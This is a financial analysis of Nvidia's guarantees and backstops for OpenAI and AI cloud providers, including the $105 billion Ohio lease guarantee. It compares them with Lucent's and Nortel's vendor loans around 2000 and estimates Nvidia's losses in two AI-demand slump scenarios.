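Any payment would go to the landlord, an SB Energy affiliate, which will probably owe money to lenders for the buildings. SB Energy hadn't settled how to finance the deal when the companies announced it. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data* (Rooprai and Bautzer) cites people with knowledge of the plans, who said the money would come from shareholders, project loans and possibly bonds.

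The published version of the contract omits some formulas and deadlines, but the main steps are clear. OpenAI has to become insolvent, or miss payments and not catch up in the time allowed, and the landlord has to intend to end the lease. Before ending it, the landlord must warn Nvidia, which can pay the arrears itself to keep the lease going.

If that doesn't solve the problem, Nvidia chooses what to do. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, which would leave it paying rent instead of a lump sum. It can tell the landlord to look for a new tenant or a buyer. It can also let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while covering some of the costs.

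When the landlord finds a new tenant or sells the site, Nvidia pays the gap between what the landlord recovers and a guaranteed minimum value. Suppose the $105 billion were split evenly across the nine data centres, at about $11.7 billion each. If OpenAI stopped paying for one soon after moving in, and the landlord sold it for $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $4.7 billion. It would owe the full $105 billion only if OpenAI abandoned all nine early on and the landlord could recover nothing.

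The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* overstates the importance of this design. Nvidia describes the guarantee as covering parts of the lease and power payments as well as the minimum value. Even a promise about the building's value is largely a promise about future rent, because a data centre is worth little to a buyer unless someone will pay rent for it.

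OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses. That agreement would be valuable if OpenAI ran short of cash for a few months, but as The Next Web points out, a claim on an insolvent company isn't worth much. The tenant named in the lease is an OpenAI affiliate whose parent company has guaranteed its obligations. While claiming from Nvidia, the landlord must also pursue the parent company and any insurance, and whatever it collects from them reduces what Nvidia owes.

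In November 2026, when Nvidia's guarantees for all customers had reached $118 billion, Kress clarified that Nvidia would have to pay only if certain partners defaulted and the other conditions were met, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). She was right, but the Ohio conditions would be fairly easy to meet if OpenAI went bankrupt after moving in. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI, which launched its main product in 2022, can pay rent until the late 2040s.

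### Weighing the guarantee against chip sales

Kress estimated in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* that each generation of hardware at the site could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Even the lower figure is well above the $105 billion cap, and OpenAI could replace the hardware several times in 20 years.

However, the cap is a possible loss, while part of Nvidia's sales revenue goes to the cost of making the chips. At its recent gross margin of 75%, one generation would yield about $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit. Nvidia would need to sell about $140 billion of hardware to offset paying the full $105 billion, so one full generation would be enough, though only barely at the lower estimate.

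OpenAI also has to find the money for that hardware, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Nvidia puts the total cost of a gigawatt of infrastructure at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than* (Hong, 2026). The first 4.25 gigawatts would therefore cost $213 billion to $255 billion, most of it for Nvidia's products. If OpenAI leased the buildings but couldn't afford the hardware, Nvidia would have taken on the risk of the guarantee without making those sales.

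The phases give Nvidia some protection against this. If OpenAI failed after filling three of the nine data centres, Nvidia would have guaranteed roughly $35 billion and earned $38 billion to $50 billion of gross profit on the chips inside. It would still make a small net gain if those buildings were worthless, provided OpenAI had paid for the chips.

But counting several generations of sales against the guarantee would be a mistake. If OpenAI failed in year four, it wouldn't buy the next generation, and Nvidia would need a new tenant to buy it. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would probably lose most of their value at the same time.

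The comparison also attributes all the sales to the guarantee, but OpenAI already uses Nvidia chips and would presumably have bought many of these for other sites. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, so the first part of the Ohio campus is only about a third of what Nvidia expects OpenAI to buy. The guarantee's benefit to Nvidia is the profit on chips that OpenAI would otherwise have bought later, bought from a rival such as AMD, or not bought at all. Nobody outside the two companies can measure that profit, but it must be less than the profit on the full $150 billion to $200 billion.

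### How investors reacted in July

Investors first heard of a much larger guarantee in late July, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering one of about $250 billion for the whole campus. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, Hong reports. That was a loss of about $220 billion in market value, based on the average price Nvidia had recently paid in share buybacks.

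The guarantee alone can hardly explain a fall that large, since investors would have had to expect Nvidia to lose nearly all of the $250 billion. Some investors may have concluded that one of the biggest buyers of AI chips couldn't pay for its expansion without help from the seller, which would make Nvidia's other sales look less secure too. Unrelated news may also have contributed.

The Next Web reports that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt also reached a record in July because of worries about circular financing. Investors pay a yearly fee for this insurance, called a credit-default swap, which pays out if Nvidia fails to repay its debts.

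A record price doesn't by itself mean that investors expected Nvidia to default. Under the common assumption that lenders would get back 40% of their money after a default, even a fee of 100 basis points would imply only about a 1.7% chance of default in a given year. The true chance would probably be lower, because the fee also rewards the seller for taking the risk.

By 14 August Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, and three days later it signed for $105 billion. Hong links the reduction to investors' worries about circular financing, but most of the cut comes from covering less of the campus. The July proposal covered 10 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt, and the August guarantee comes to $24.7 billion per gigawatt. If the 10 gigawatts referred to the campus's power plants, which can support about 8 gigawatts of computing, the guarantee per gigawatt of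 computing fell by about a fifth.

Nvidia can still choose to support the rest of the campus. At the August rate, another 3.8 gigawatts would add about $94 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion.

### Critics and Huang's reply

Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry about "a never-ending loop of AI deals". She added that some circularity was inevitable with so few large companies in the field, and that what mattered most was whether the investments would earn decent returns. The industry analyst Peddie wrote in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that Nvidia was "shifting from a tech company to a finance company". That is an exaggeration, since Nvidia still gets nearly all its revenue from selling technology. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, by contrast, approved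 of how Nvidia had disclosed and justified its guarantees.

Huang denied that the deal was circular and said Nvidia was "securing long-lived infrastructure". In its post about the campus, Nvidia asked whether this was circular financing and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The website The State of AI noted that the post does not mention the $105 billion guarantee.

Nvidia has a point about the flow of money. Under the 2025 plan, it would have given cash to a customer buying its chips. The guarantee sends no money to OpenAI and, if all goes well, none to the landlord. Other companies give similar help, and The Next Web reports that Google did so for Anthropic in July.

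But the answer doesn't explain where OpenAI will get the rent. OpenAI says it will pay from its growing revenue and from money it raises, some of which could come from Nvidia, one of its investors. The answer also doesn't settle whether the sales depend on Nvidia's support. For this site they evidently do, given the landlord's condition, although OpenAI might have found another site.

Nvidia argues that if OpenAI defaults, another company could use the site, because so many AI developers already work with Nvidia's chips. This is plausible if OpenAI fails by losing customers to a competitor, which would then need more computing power. If demand for AI falls everywhere, the landlord would be looking for tenants for 4.25 gigawatts of capacity just as other companies were giving up space. Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the chips could make this harder, since Google and Amazon would have less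 use for a campus where they couldn't install their own. Nvidia might then have to choose between waiving that right and paying more under the guarantee.

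## Lucent and Nortel: the comparison with telecom vendor loans

Critics who expect Nvidia's support for its customers to end badly most often cite Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. Around 2000, Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel lent large sums to new telephone and internet carriers, which spent much of the money on the lenders' equipment. Many of the carriers soon went bankrupt. Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in November 2025, seven months before it introduced the revenue-sharing offer.

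### The loans and the losses

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition. The new carriers had to build networks before they had many customers, and equipment makers competed to finance them. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report, explained that some customers wouldn't consider a bid unless the supplier also arranged long-term financing. Nortel Networks sometimes paid for installation and day-to-day expenses as well, according to its *Form 10-K*.

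The table's figures come from both filings, except Nortel's 2000 sales of $28 billion, which come from CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*. Nortel reported its loans after subtracting expected losses, so the table adds those losses back. Lucent's financial year ended in September and Nortel's in December.

| | Lucent | Nortel |
|---|---|---|
| Financing promised to customers, end of 2000 | $8.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
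| As a share of 2000 sales | 28% | 20% |
| Amount customers had borrowed, end of 2000 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Amount customers had borrowed, end of 2001 | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Expected loss on the 2001 borrowing | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

By the end of 2001, Lucent and Nortel both expected to lose about two-thirds of what their customers had borrowed from them. They had planned to pass most of these loans on to banks and other investors, but in 2001 Nortel found far fewer lenders willing to take them, partly because its customers' credit and its own had worsened. Telecom companies accounted for 25.8% of all corporate bond defaults by value that year, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

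Lucent had described its credit reviews as "disciplined", but its treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, found when she arrived that the sales staff had ignored warnings about customers' credit, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). They had used Lucent's financing to close deals, even unprofitable ones, to keep revenue growing at the pace Wall Street liked.

Falling sales and gross profit were a larger problem for Lucent than bad loans, however. It set aside $2.2 billion for unpaid bills and loans in fiscal 2001 and another $1.3 billion in 2002. In 2001 alone, its sales fell by $7.6 billion and its gross profit by $9.7 billion. Lucent attributed about half of the fall in its American sales to its largest customers, including Verizon and AT&T, so a supplier that had refused to lend to any start-up would still have had a terrible year. Most of the rest of the fall came from the new carriers.

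### How the Winstar loan failed

Winstar, one of the new carriers, used small rooftop dishes to connect office buildings. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. According to Judge Sloviter's appeals court opinion in *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), Winstar had to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. Lucent was supposed to build the network but didn't yet have all the skills it needed, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do the work. Lucent was therefore lending to Winstar, selling to it and paying it for construction at the same time.

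The arrangement seemed to work at first. In May 2000, Winstar repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent, using a new bank loan and money from other investors. The same month, Lucent opened a second credit line that let Winstar owe up to $1 billion at a time, and accepted weaker security.

After a 21-day trial, the bankruptcy court found that Lucent had used the loan to control its customer. Lucent had threatened to stop lending unless Winstar bought equipment early, including some that Winstar never needed. Part of that equipment stayed in Lucent's own facilities. In the last month of a quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent as in other months, which helped Lucent report higher sales. The court concluded that Winstar had become "a mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues".

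In late 2000 Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, lent Winstar $200 million. Lucent demanded the money and received $188 million of it in December. Winstar filed for bankruptcy the following April and sued Lucent for $10 billion; Lucent denied any wrongdoing, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from the bankrupt company but later agreed with the trustee that its secured claims entitled it to about $21 million, subject to the outcome of their dispute. Lucent also had to give back the $188 million.

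### Who compares Nvidia to Lucent

Jim Chanos, an investor known for exposing Enron's accounts, called Nvidia's customer financing "Lucent 2.0" in November 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* (2025). He stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell. He argued that AI companies such as Elon Musk's xAI were using off-balance-sheet debt to buy chips, which would make the industry unstable if growth stalled. Most of that debt is owed to lenders other than Nvidia, so his argument fits the telecom crash as a whole better than it fits Lucent's loans.

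Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote that Nvidia and other AI companies had "suspicious revenue recognition" because they invest in their customers, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Lucent's accounting problem was separate from its loans. In a complaint about sales in fiscal 2000, the SEC alleged that Lucent employees won orders with undisclosed credits and side agreements, and that Lucent recorded revenue that accounting rules didn't allow. The coverage of Burry's remarks describes no such side deal at Nvidia.

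The venture investor Tunguz calculated that Lucent's $8.1 billion of commitments equaled 24% of its sales, while Nvidia's $110 billion of investments equaled 67% of Nvidia's. (His percentage for Lucent is lower than the 28% in the table because he used sales of $33.6 billion, which appear to include businesses that Lucent later separated.) But about $100 billion of Nvidia's total was a planned investment in OpenAI that Nvidia never made on that scale. Without it, Nvidia's percentage drops to about 6%.

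Even Zitron, one of Nvidia's harshest critics, had doubts about the comparison. He wrote in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* that Nvidia had plenty of money and that its deals with CoreWeave and Lambda were less risky than Lucent's loans. In *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*, he argued that Huang had copied Lucent's tactics but was "smart enough to make everybody else carry the risk". The claim that others carry the risk doesn't fit the guarantees Nvidia had signed by August 2026.

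Chanos, Burry and Tunguz made these arguments before the July offer. Critics of the offer itself have focused more on demand than on Lucent. In *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, Jander linked the fall in Nvidia's shares after the announcement to doubts about how much computing AI companies need. Bloomberg had reported the same day that Meta was preparing to sell computing capacity, which some investors took as a sign that it had bought too many chips. Meta may equally have been responding to the high prices others were paying to rent chips. Jander also saw the revenue share as another circular arrangement, and noted that Huang had called such concerns "ridiculous".

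Burry returned to the subject in late August, this time focusing on the OpenAI guarantee. He accused investors of "whistling past the graveyard", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee* (2026). In November, the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar considered what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026).

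### Nvidia's November 2025 memo

Nvidia sent stock analysts a memo in November 2025 to answer Burry and several online writers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025). Zitron quotes long passages from it. The company wrote that, unlike Lucent, it didn't depend on vendor financing to grow. It said customers in a typical vendor financing arrangement pay over several years, whereas its own generally had to pay shortly after delivery.

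As evidence, Nvidia gave its days sales outstanding, a measure of how long customers take to pay. Customers owed it about $33 billion, and it had sold $57 billion of products in a 91-day quarter, so the average bill was outstanding for 53 days. Lucent's figure in September 2000 was 114 days. Nvidia's average can include customers who pay in advance and others who take much longer than 53 days, though some reports took it to mean that every customer pays within that time. The average had risen to 60 days by July 2026.

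The July offer fits the memo's definition, since a neocloud pays for its chips around the time they arrive. But the definition would also leave out some of what Lucent did. Of the $8.1 billion Lucent had promised by September 2000, $1.4 billion was in guarantees. When a supplier guarantees a customer's bank loan, it can collect its bill promptly, so its payment times look healthy even if the customer is likely to default. Nvidia's promise to pay for unsold capacity wouldn't affect its payment times either.

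Nvidia's broader statement about growth is harder to reconcile with the offer, since Nvidia expects the offer to bring it extra chip sales. But little of the growth Nvidia had reported by July 2026 can have come from the offer, because Sharon AI and Firmus planned to install their chips in 2027 and 2028.

The memo's account of Nvidia's guarantees was soon out of date. In November 2025 Nvidia reported one guarantee, with a maximum exposure of $860 million, partly covered by $470 million in escrow. That figure evidently excluded the $6.3 billion CoreWeave backstop, which is a commitment to buy services. Nine months later Nvidia disclosed a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion, about 126 times as much.

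### Kress's defence

Kress answered the critics on Nvidia's earnings call in August 2026. "[W]e know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." According to Gerut, she argued that the leading AI labs had proven technology and fast-growing use, and that only a shortage of computing power was holding them back. "We expect them to become the largest technology companies in history," she said. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026) reports that she also announced plans for "selective credit enhancement" covering nearly two gigawatts of computing for another AI lab.

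She called Nvidia's risk "limited" and expected excellent returns from chip sales, wider use of Nvidia's technology and any gain on the shares. The labs would supply about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. If one of them changed its plans, others could use the equipment, because Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable".

Kress made a separate argument about the neoclouds. "Independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits," she said. "We're not making loans." Unlike Lucent, Nvidia makes no loans under the July offer, but it can still lose money on its guarantees.

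Her point about independent capital is less reassuring than it sounds, because Winstar had plenty of it. By May 2000 it had raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion in public debt, and banks had agreed to lend it $1.15 billion, but it was bankrupt eleven months later. Winstar's lenders had more reason to be careful than a bank that can count on payments from Nvidia.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

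A supplier that lends to a customer pays out cash at the start, while Nvidia pays a neocloud only if capacity goes unsold. But a lender can often stop lending when a customer gets into trouble. Nortel's unused loan commitments fell from $4.1 billion to $1.6 billion in 2001, partly because customers no longer met the conditions for borrowing or had cut their orders. Nvidia can't withdraw in the same way when a neocloud loses its customers, because that is the risk it has insured.

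The comparison is weakest on the supplier's own finances. Lucent's operations used more cash than they brought in for three years in a row, including two in which it reported profits of $2.4 billion and $1.4 billion. By August 2001 the rating agencies had cut its debt below investment grade. Nvidia made about $72 billion of gross profit in the July 2026 quarter. If the AI clouds it supports could not rent out any of the capacity it has guaranteed, its $36 billion of commitments would cost it roughly $6 billion a year.

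Nvidia's support isn't small relative to its sales if its guarantees are counted. At the July quarter's pace, the $36 billion equals about 9% of a year's sales, compared with 28% for Lucent. Adding the $108.5 billion of guarantees brings it to 38%, although most of them won't take effect before 2028. Profits made during a boom are also a poor guide to what a company can afford afterwards. Lucent's gross margin fell from 40.5% to 9.7% in a single year.

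Some of Nvidia's borrowers are even less established than Lucent's were. Winstar had sales of about $446 million in 1999, according to Zitron, when it had a $2 billion credit line. Sharon AI's sales were running at less than $8 million a year when Nvidia promised it $4.9 billion. Sharon AI will depend on customers it mostly hasn't signed yet.

Kress has some evidence that such customers can pay. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 20 AI companies, including Cursor, Figma and Together AI, had annualized revenue of more than $1 billion in August 2026, up from 13 in the last quarter of the previous year. Some of this revenue may be counted twice, since Together AI sells computing to other developers. Kress also said that much of the venture capital going into AI is spent on GPUs or cloud rental, which she presented as good news for Nvidia. This is one of the closest parallels with telecom, because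 the new carriers were also spending investors' money, and the FDIC lists the loss of outside capital among the reasons they failed.

If a customer fails, Nvidia's equipment is much easier to rent to someone else than Lucent's was. Huang called the risk low because other customers could take over the computing capacity, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*. When the Australian carrier One.Tel collapsed in 2001, Lucent was left owning a nearly finished mobile network. But GPUs lose value while idle, because they have to compete with faster models within a year or two. Unused fibre-optic cable can still be useful a decade later.

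Equipment that is easy to reuse can also hurt its manufacturer. In its 2001 filing, Nortel Networks warned investors that failed companies were selling used equipment, sometimes Nortel's own, that competed with its new products. If many neoclouds failed, cheap second-hand GPUs would reduce Nvidia's guarantee payments, but only by taking customers from its new chips.

The two cases differ most clearly in how much of the equipment is in use. Winstar bought equipment it never needed, and other carriers laid far more fibre than their customers could fill. Kress said in November 2025 that cloud providers "remain sold out" and that their Nvidia chips were busy, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. The 2026 shortage also suggests that installed chips are being used. But most of the chips covered by the July offer aren't installed yet, and Nvidia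 has promised to pay for idle ones into the 2030s. Lucent was also increasing production in fiscal 2000 to meet expected orders, and its sales fell by 26% the next year.

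## What Nvidia would lose if demand for rented chips fell

By late August 2026 Nvidia had promised to pay up to $164.5 billion if its customers couldn't rent out their capacity, pay their landlords or take over leases Nvidia had signed for them. That is about six months of Nvidia's operating profit at its autumn 2026 rate. But a slump that triggered these promises would also cut chip sales, and until about 2030 the lost sales would probably cost Nvidia three or four times as much as the promises.

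### What Nvidia has promised

Most of the table's figures come from Nvidia's quarterly report and are as of 26 July 2026. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee in August, and one figure is for October. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 begins in early 2027.

| Form of support | What makes Nvidia pay | The most it could pay or lose | When | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pay for AI clouds' unsold capacity | The cloud can't rent the capacity to others | $36 billion | $6 billion to $8 billion a year in fiscal 2028 to 2031, then $9 billion | The capacity, and a share of the rent in good years |
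| Leases Nvidia has signed for others | Nobody takes over the lease | $20 billion | About 15 years from fiscal 2028 or 2029 | Use of the data centres |
| Guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio leases | OpenAI defaults | $105 billion | In phases from fiscal 2029 | A site that uses almost only its hardware |
| Other guarantees | A partner defaults | $3.5 billion in July, about $13 billion in October | Five to seven years for AI clouds' leases | $712 million in escrow against losses |
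| Shares it owns | Nothing, as it has already bought them | $99 billion | Already spent | Any rise in their value |
| Shares it has promised to buy | The companies meet agreed conditions | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027 | The shares |
| Unpaid bills | A customer doesn't pay for its chips | $63.1 billion | Up to a year after delivery | Nothing beyond the sale |

Nvidia could lose money on the leases in the second row even if no one defaults. It has leased data centres that it doesn't plan to occupy, and it expects to transfer the leases to other companies. Until it does, it remains the tenant, at an average rent of about $1.3 billion a year. Nvidia can easily afford that, but few companies would want to take over the leases in a weak market.

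Nvidia might also struggle to use the capacity that AI clouds can't sell. It has already arranged to rent $7 billion of computing for its own researchers in fiscal 2029, and the AI clouds could leave it with another $8 billion of capacity that year. It warns investors that it may lack "the operational ability to use or resell" everything it has agreed to buy. The estimates below therefore treat these payments as lost.

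Nvidia's guarantees rose from $108.5 billion in August, when it signed the Ohio deal, to $118 billion in October, International Business Times reports. The Ohio guarantee was still $105 billion, so the others had nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion in July to $13 billion. The increase most likely came from the credit support for nearly two gigawatts of computing that Kress announced in August for a second AI lab. If so, Nvidia has signed only part of that support or is covering much less of the cost than in Ohio, where the rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt would bring the total to almost $50 billion. New guarantees of AI clouds' leases could also explain the increase. If the first two rows of the table haven't changed since July, Nvidia's promises now total about $174 billion.

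Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because the largest guarantee hadn't taken effect and customers were competing for chips throughout 2026.

Headlines often give much larger totals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* appears to add up every future commitment in Nvidia's late-August report, including the Ohio guarantee. Besides the $164.5 billion, those commitments were $279 billion for memory and other supplies, $29 billion for cloud computing and $25 billion for data centres that Nvidia will use itself, $25 billion for shares and $8 billion for equipment. They add up to $530.5 billion, of which only $108.5 billion is guarantees. Tunguz's total of $581 billion includes $101 billion of shares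 Nvidia already owns.

The Information's figure of more than $170 billion for neoclouds is closer to the amount at risk, but it probably includes the $105 billion guarantee tied to OpenAI, which isn't a neocloud. Without that guarantee, Nvidia's promises came to $59.5 billion in July.

### Shares in customers and unpaid bills

About half of the $99 billion of shares that Nvidia owns is in listed companies and half is in private ones. Nvidia doesn't report how much of the total is in its customers, but Kress said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs alone.

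Nvidia's shareholdings have added to its profit during the boom. In the six months to July it recorded $23.7 billion of gains on them, mostly on paper, which made up a sixth of its profit before tax. If a slump halved the value of these holdings, Nvidia would report a loss of about $50 billion, though it wouldn't have to pay out any cash. In July, temporary restrictions prevented it from selling $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion of listed holdings, so it might not be able to sell in time.

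The average time customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days, which in effect delayed about $16 billion of cash, but the rise is less worrying than it looks. Nvidia attributes it to longer terms for certain investment-grade customers, who get between 90 days and a year to pay. Five companies owed 70% of the unpaid bills in July, which fits that explanation better than it fits a general slowdown in payments.

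Neoclouds probably owe Nvidia little of this money directly. A neocloud that buys its servers from Dell owes Dell for them, and Dell would take the first loss if the neocloud failed.

Longer payment terms reduce the cash Nvidia has available. Its operations brought in $24.1 billion in cash in the July quarter, less than half the previous quarter's total, although revenue grew 18%. Nvidia attributes the drop to higher taxes and to money tied up in things like unpaid customer bills and stocks of parts. Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees in cash, so profit alone overstates how easily it could meet them in any one quarter.

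### How much Nvidia sells to neoclouds

Nvidia divides its data-centre sales between hyperscalers and a group it calls "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". The second group has made up a little under half of these sales in 2026, and Kress expects its share to settle at roughly half.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | AI clouds, industry and enterprises | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
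| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The second group includes carmakers, banks, hospitals and governments, and Nvidia doesn't publish a separate figure for neoclouds. We can make a rough estimate from Kress's remarks on Nvidia's August investor call. She expected neoclouds' installed capacity to grow from about three gigawatts at the end of 2025 to eight at the end of 2026, and said Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell chips, the generation that made up most of its sales. At that rate, the five new gigawatts would bring in about $125 billion.

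That would be about three-quarters of the group's sales in fiscal 2027, if the last quarter matches the third. The estimate could easily be off by a quarter or more, because neoclouds may have bought some of these chips in 2025 and will install others in 2027. But the other buyers look fairly small. Nvidia sold $8 billion to carmakers for their own data centres over twelve months, and $7 billion to financial services, manufacturing and health care combined.

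Most of these neocloud purchases depend on the same market for rented computing as the July offer, though not on the offer itself. Nvidia is therefore much more exposed to neoclouds through its ordinary sales than through the $36 billion it has promised them.

Nvidia is also heavily exposed to the AI labs. It expects a quarter of its business to come from labs it supports, which would be about $180 billion of the roughly $720 billion in revenue that its forecasts imply for fiscal 2028. Kress said that the rest of the chips would go to investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one". Nvidia itself would be the backer of any AI clouds in the second group that took the July offer.

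### Two versions of a slump

If the AI clouds in the July agreements couldn't rent out any of the capacity Nvidia has guaranteed, Nvidia would pay an average of $6 billion a year for about six years. Its largest annual payment before fiscal 2032 would be $8 billion, in fiscal 2029. Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating profit in the quarter to October 2026, so $8 billion is about nine days of operating profit at that rate.

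A small fall in sales would do as much damage. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia makes about $142 billion of gross profit a year from data-centre customers other than hyperscalers. If those sales fell by 6%, that profit would fall by more than $8 billion.

The next table estimates the losses in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. It assumes that without a slump, Nvidia's sales and profit would stay at their October 2026 pace, with operating profit of $310 billion a year.

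In the neocloud slump, Nvidia loses half of its sales to data-centre customers other than hyperscalers. If the estimate above is right, this would happen if neoclouds cut their orders by two-thirds and the other customers in this group kept buying. In the wider AI slump, Nvidia also loses a third of its sales to hyperscalers, and OpenAI abandons the first Ohio data centre soon after moving in. Both scenarios assume the worst case for Nvidia's promises, in which the guaranteed capacity stands empty, every partner with another guarantee defaults, and Nvidia recovers nothing.

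| Loss in fiscal 2029 | Neocloud slump | Wider AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on lost sales | $71 billion | $131 billion |
| Payments for AI clouds' unsold capacity | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Leases that nobody takes over | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Guarantees outside Ohio | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Ohio guarantee | $0 | $12 billion |
| Total | $93 billion | $165 billion |
| Operating profit left | $217 billion | $145 billion |

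Lost sales account for more than three-quarters of the damage in both cases, even though the table exaggerates the payments, because some partners would survive and landlords would find some new tenants. Nvidia would remain very profitable. The wider slump would cut its total revenue by about 38%, more than the 26% Lucent lost in 2001, but Lucent started with much thinner margins.

Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments would make the wider slump worse for the company. They don't count as customer support because Nvidia doesn't owe the money on customers' behalf, but it ordered the parts expecting customers to keep buying. Of the total, $267 billion falls due by January 2029. The table assumes that Nvidia can avoid paying for parts it no longer needs. The parts for $175 billion of lost sales would cost about $44 billion. If Nvidia had to pay for them and couldn't use them, its remaining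 profit would fall to about $100 billion.

That is a pessimistic assumption, because Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, and it could use some of the memory in later products. But it probably couldn't sell the surplus memory for what it paid. Kress said AI data centres are a large part of why memory is scarce, so an AI slump would lower the price.

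The Ohio guarantee would matter much more around 2030. Kress said in November that it would take effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A slump in 2027 would therefore cost Nvidia nothing under this guarantee, though it might lose the chip sales it expects from the site. All nine data centres should be open by 2030. If OpenAI then abandoned the whole campus and the landlord recovered nothing, Nvidia could owe up to $93 billion more than the table shows. That and the unusable parts would cost Nvidia nearly a year's operating profit at the October 2026 pace.

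Such a complete loss is unlikely because OpenAI would have paid some rent by then, the buildings would probably be worth something, and Nvidia could take over the leases and spread the cost over many years. Still, the guarantee for a single customer could cost Nvidia more than a quarter's profit, while paying everything it has promised AI clouds for unsold capacity would take less than half a quarter's profit.

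Nvidia has been spending its spare cash instead of saving it for such a year. In the six months to July, its operations generated $74.4 billion. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and $45.3 billion on buybacks and dividends, and it borrowed $25 billion. In September its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks. Nvidia can suspend buybacks at any time to conserve cash in an emergency. But it can't recover the money it has already returned to shareholders, and shares in AI companies would be hard to sell at a good price in a slump.

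### Why the losses would come together

AI start-ups pay for much of their rented computing with investors' money. Kress said that venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that these companies spend roughly 70% of it on computing. That comes to about $280 billion, well above Nvidia's $164 billion of data-centre sales over almost the same six months. The start-ups will spend some of that money later, and not all of it will reach Nvidia, but it is clearly a large part of the demand for Nvidia's chips.

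If investors cut back, start-ups would rent fewer chips and rental prices would fall. Neoclouds with Nvidia's support would start to claim the minimum from Nvidia. They would use that money for running costs and loan payments, and would have little reason to order more chips while the ones they had stood idle. Neoclouds without Nvidia's support would find it even harder to borrow, so they would also order fewer chips from Nvidia.

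If demand fell, neoclouds might lose business first. Hyperscalers rent from them when their own data centres are full, and can stop as contracts expire. A hyperscaler that needed 10% less computing, for instance, could cut only what it rents and keep its own chips fully used. A neocloud that depended on that hyperscaler could lose most of its business.

Hyperscalers would probably buy fewer chips as well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have $3 trillion in AI commitments, including leases and guarantees, that they don't carry as debt. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt. A company that needs to save money quickly can't easily get out of a 15-year lease, so it is likely to consider cutting orders it hasn't placed yet. New chips are among the largest of these.

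Some of the hyperscalers' demand also comes from the AI labs that Nvidia supports. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words. If OpenAI ran short of money, the cloud companies that serve it could buy less from Nvidia, and Nvidia could lose part of its investment in OpenAI. Once the Ohio data centres open, Nvidia could also lose money under the guarantee.

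Nvidia could suffer one kind of loss without the other. A neocloud might run its machines badly and fail even though demand elsewhere stays strong. Nvidia would then have to pay for any working capacity that the neocloud couldn't sell, but it could use the machines itself or find someone else to rent them, and its chip sales would barely fall.

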